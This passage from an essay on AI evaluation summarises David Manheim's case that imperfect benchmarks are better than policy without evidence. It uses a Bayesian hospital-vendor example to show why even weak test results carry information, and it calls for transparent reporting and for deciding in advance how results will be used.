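Refusing to use benchmarks would leave policymakers to rely on developers' claims and their own impressions. In *Evaluating AI is Hard; Not Evaluating AI is Stupid*, the policy researcher David Manheim accepts most of the criticisms above but still thinks imperfect evaluations are far better than making policy without evidence. Some people wrongly predicted that AI would never manage certain tasks, and others that it would surpass humans at everything by now. Manheim thinks both groups ignored useful evidence from evaluations.

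Bayes' rule supports him, at least when the alternative is an unsupported claim. If every vendor claims its product is fit for hospitals, good and bad vendors are equally likely to make the claim, so a manager who began with 50 per cent confidence should stay there. Even a fairly easy benchmark is more informative, because a low score can rule out some bad products, although a high score is only weak evidence of quality.

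This defence depends on people knowing how weak the evidence is. A manager who treats the high score as proof may do worse than one who has no score and runs a careful pilot. Manheim therefore wants evaluators to report exactly what they tested and how, and to explain what the result means in context. He also wants companies or regulators to decide what they will do with the result, because information that changes nobody's decision has no value. Before it sees any scores, the hospital could write down which result would rule a product out and which would only qualify it for a trial on the wards.
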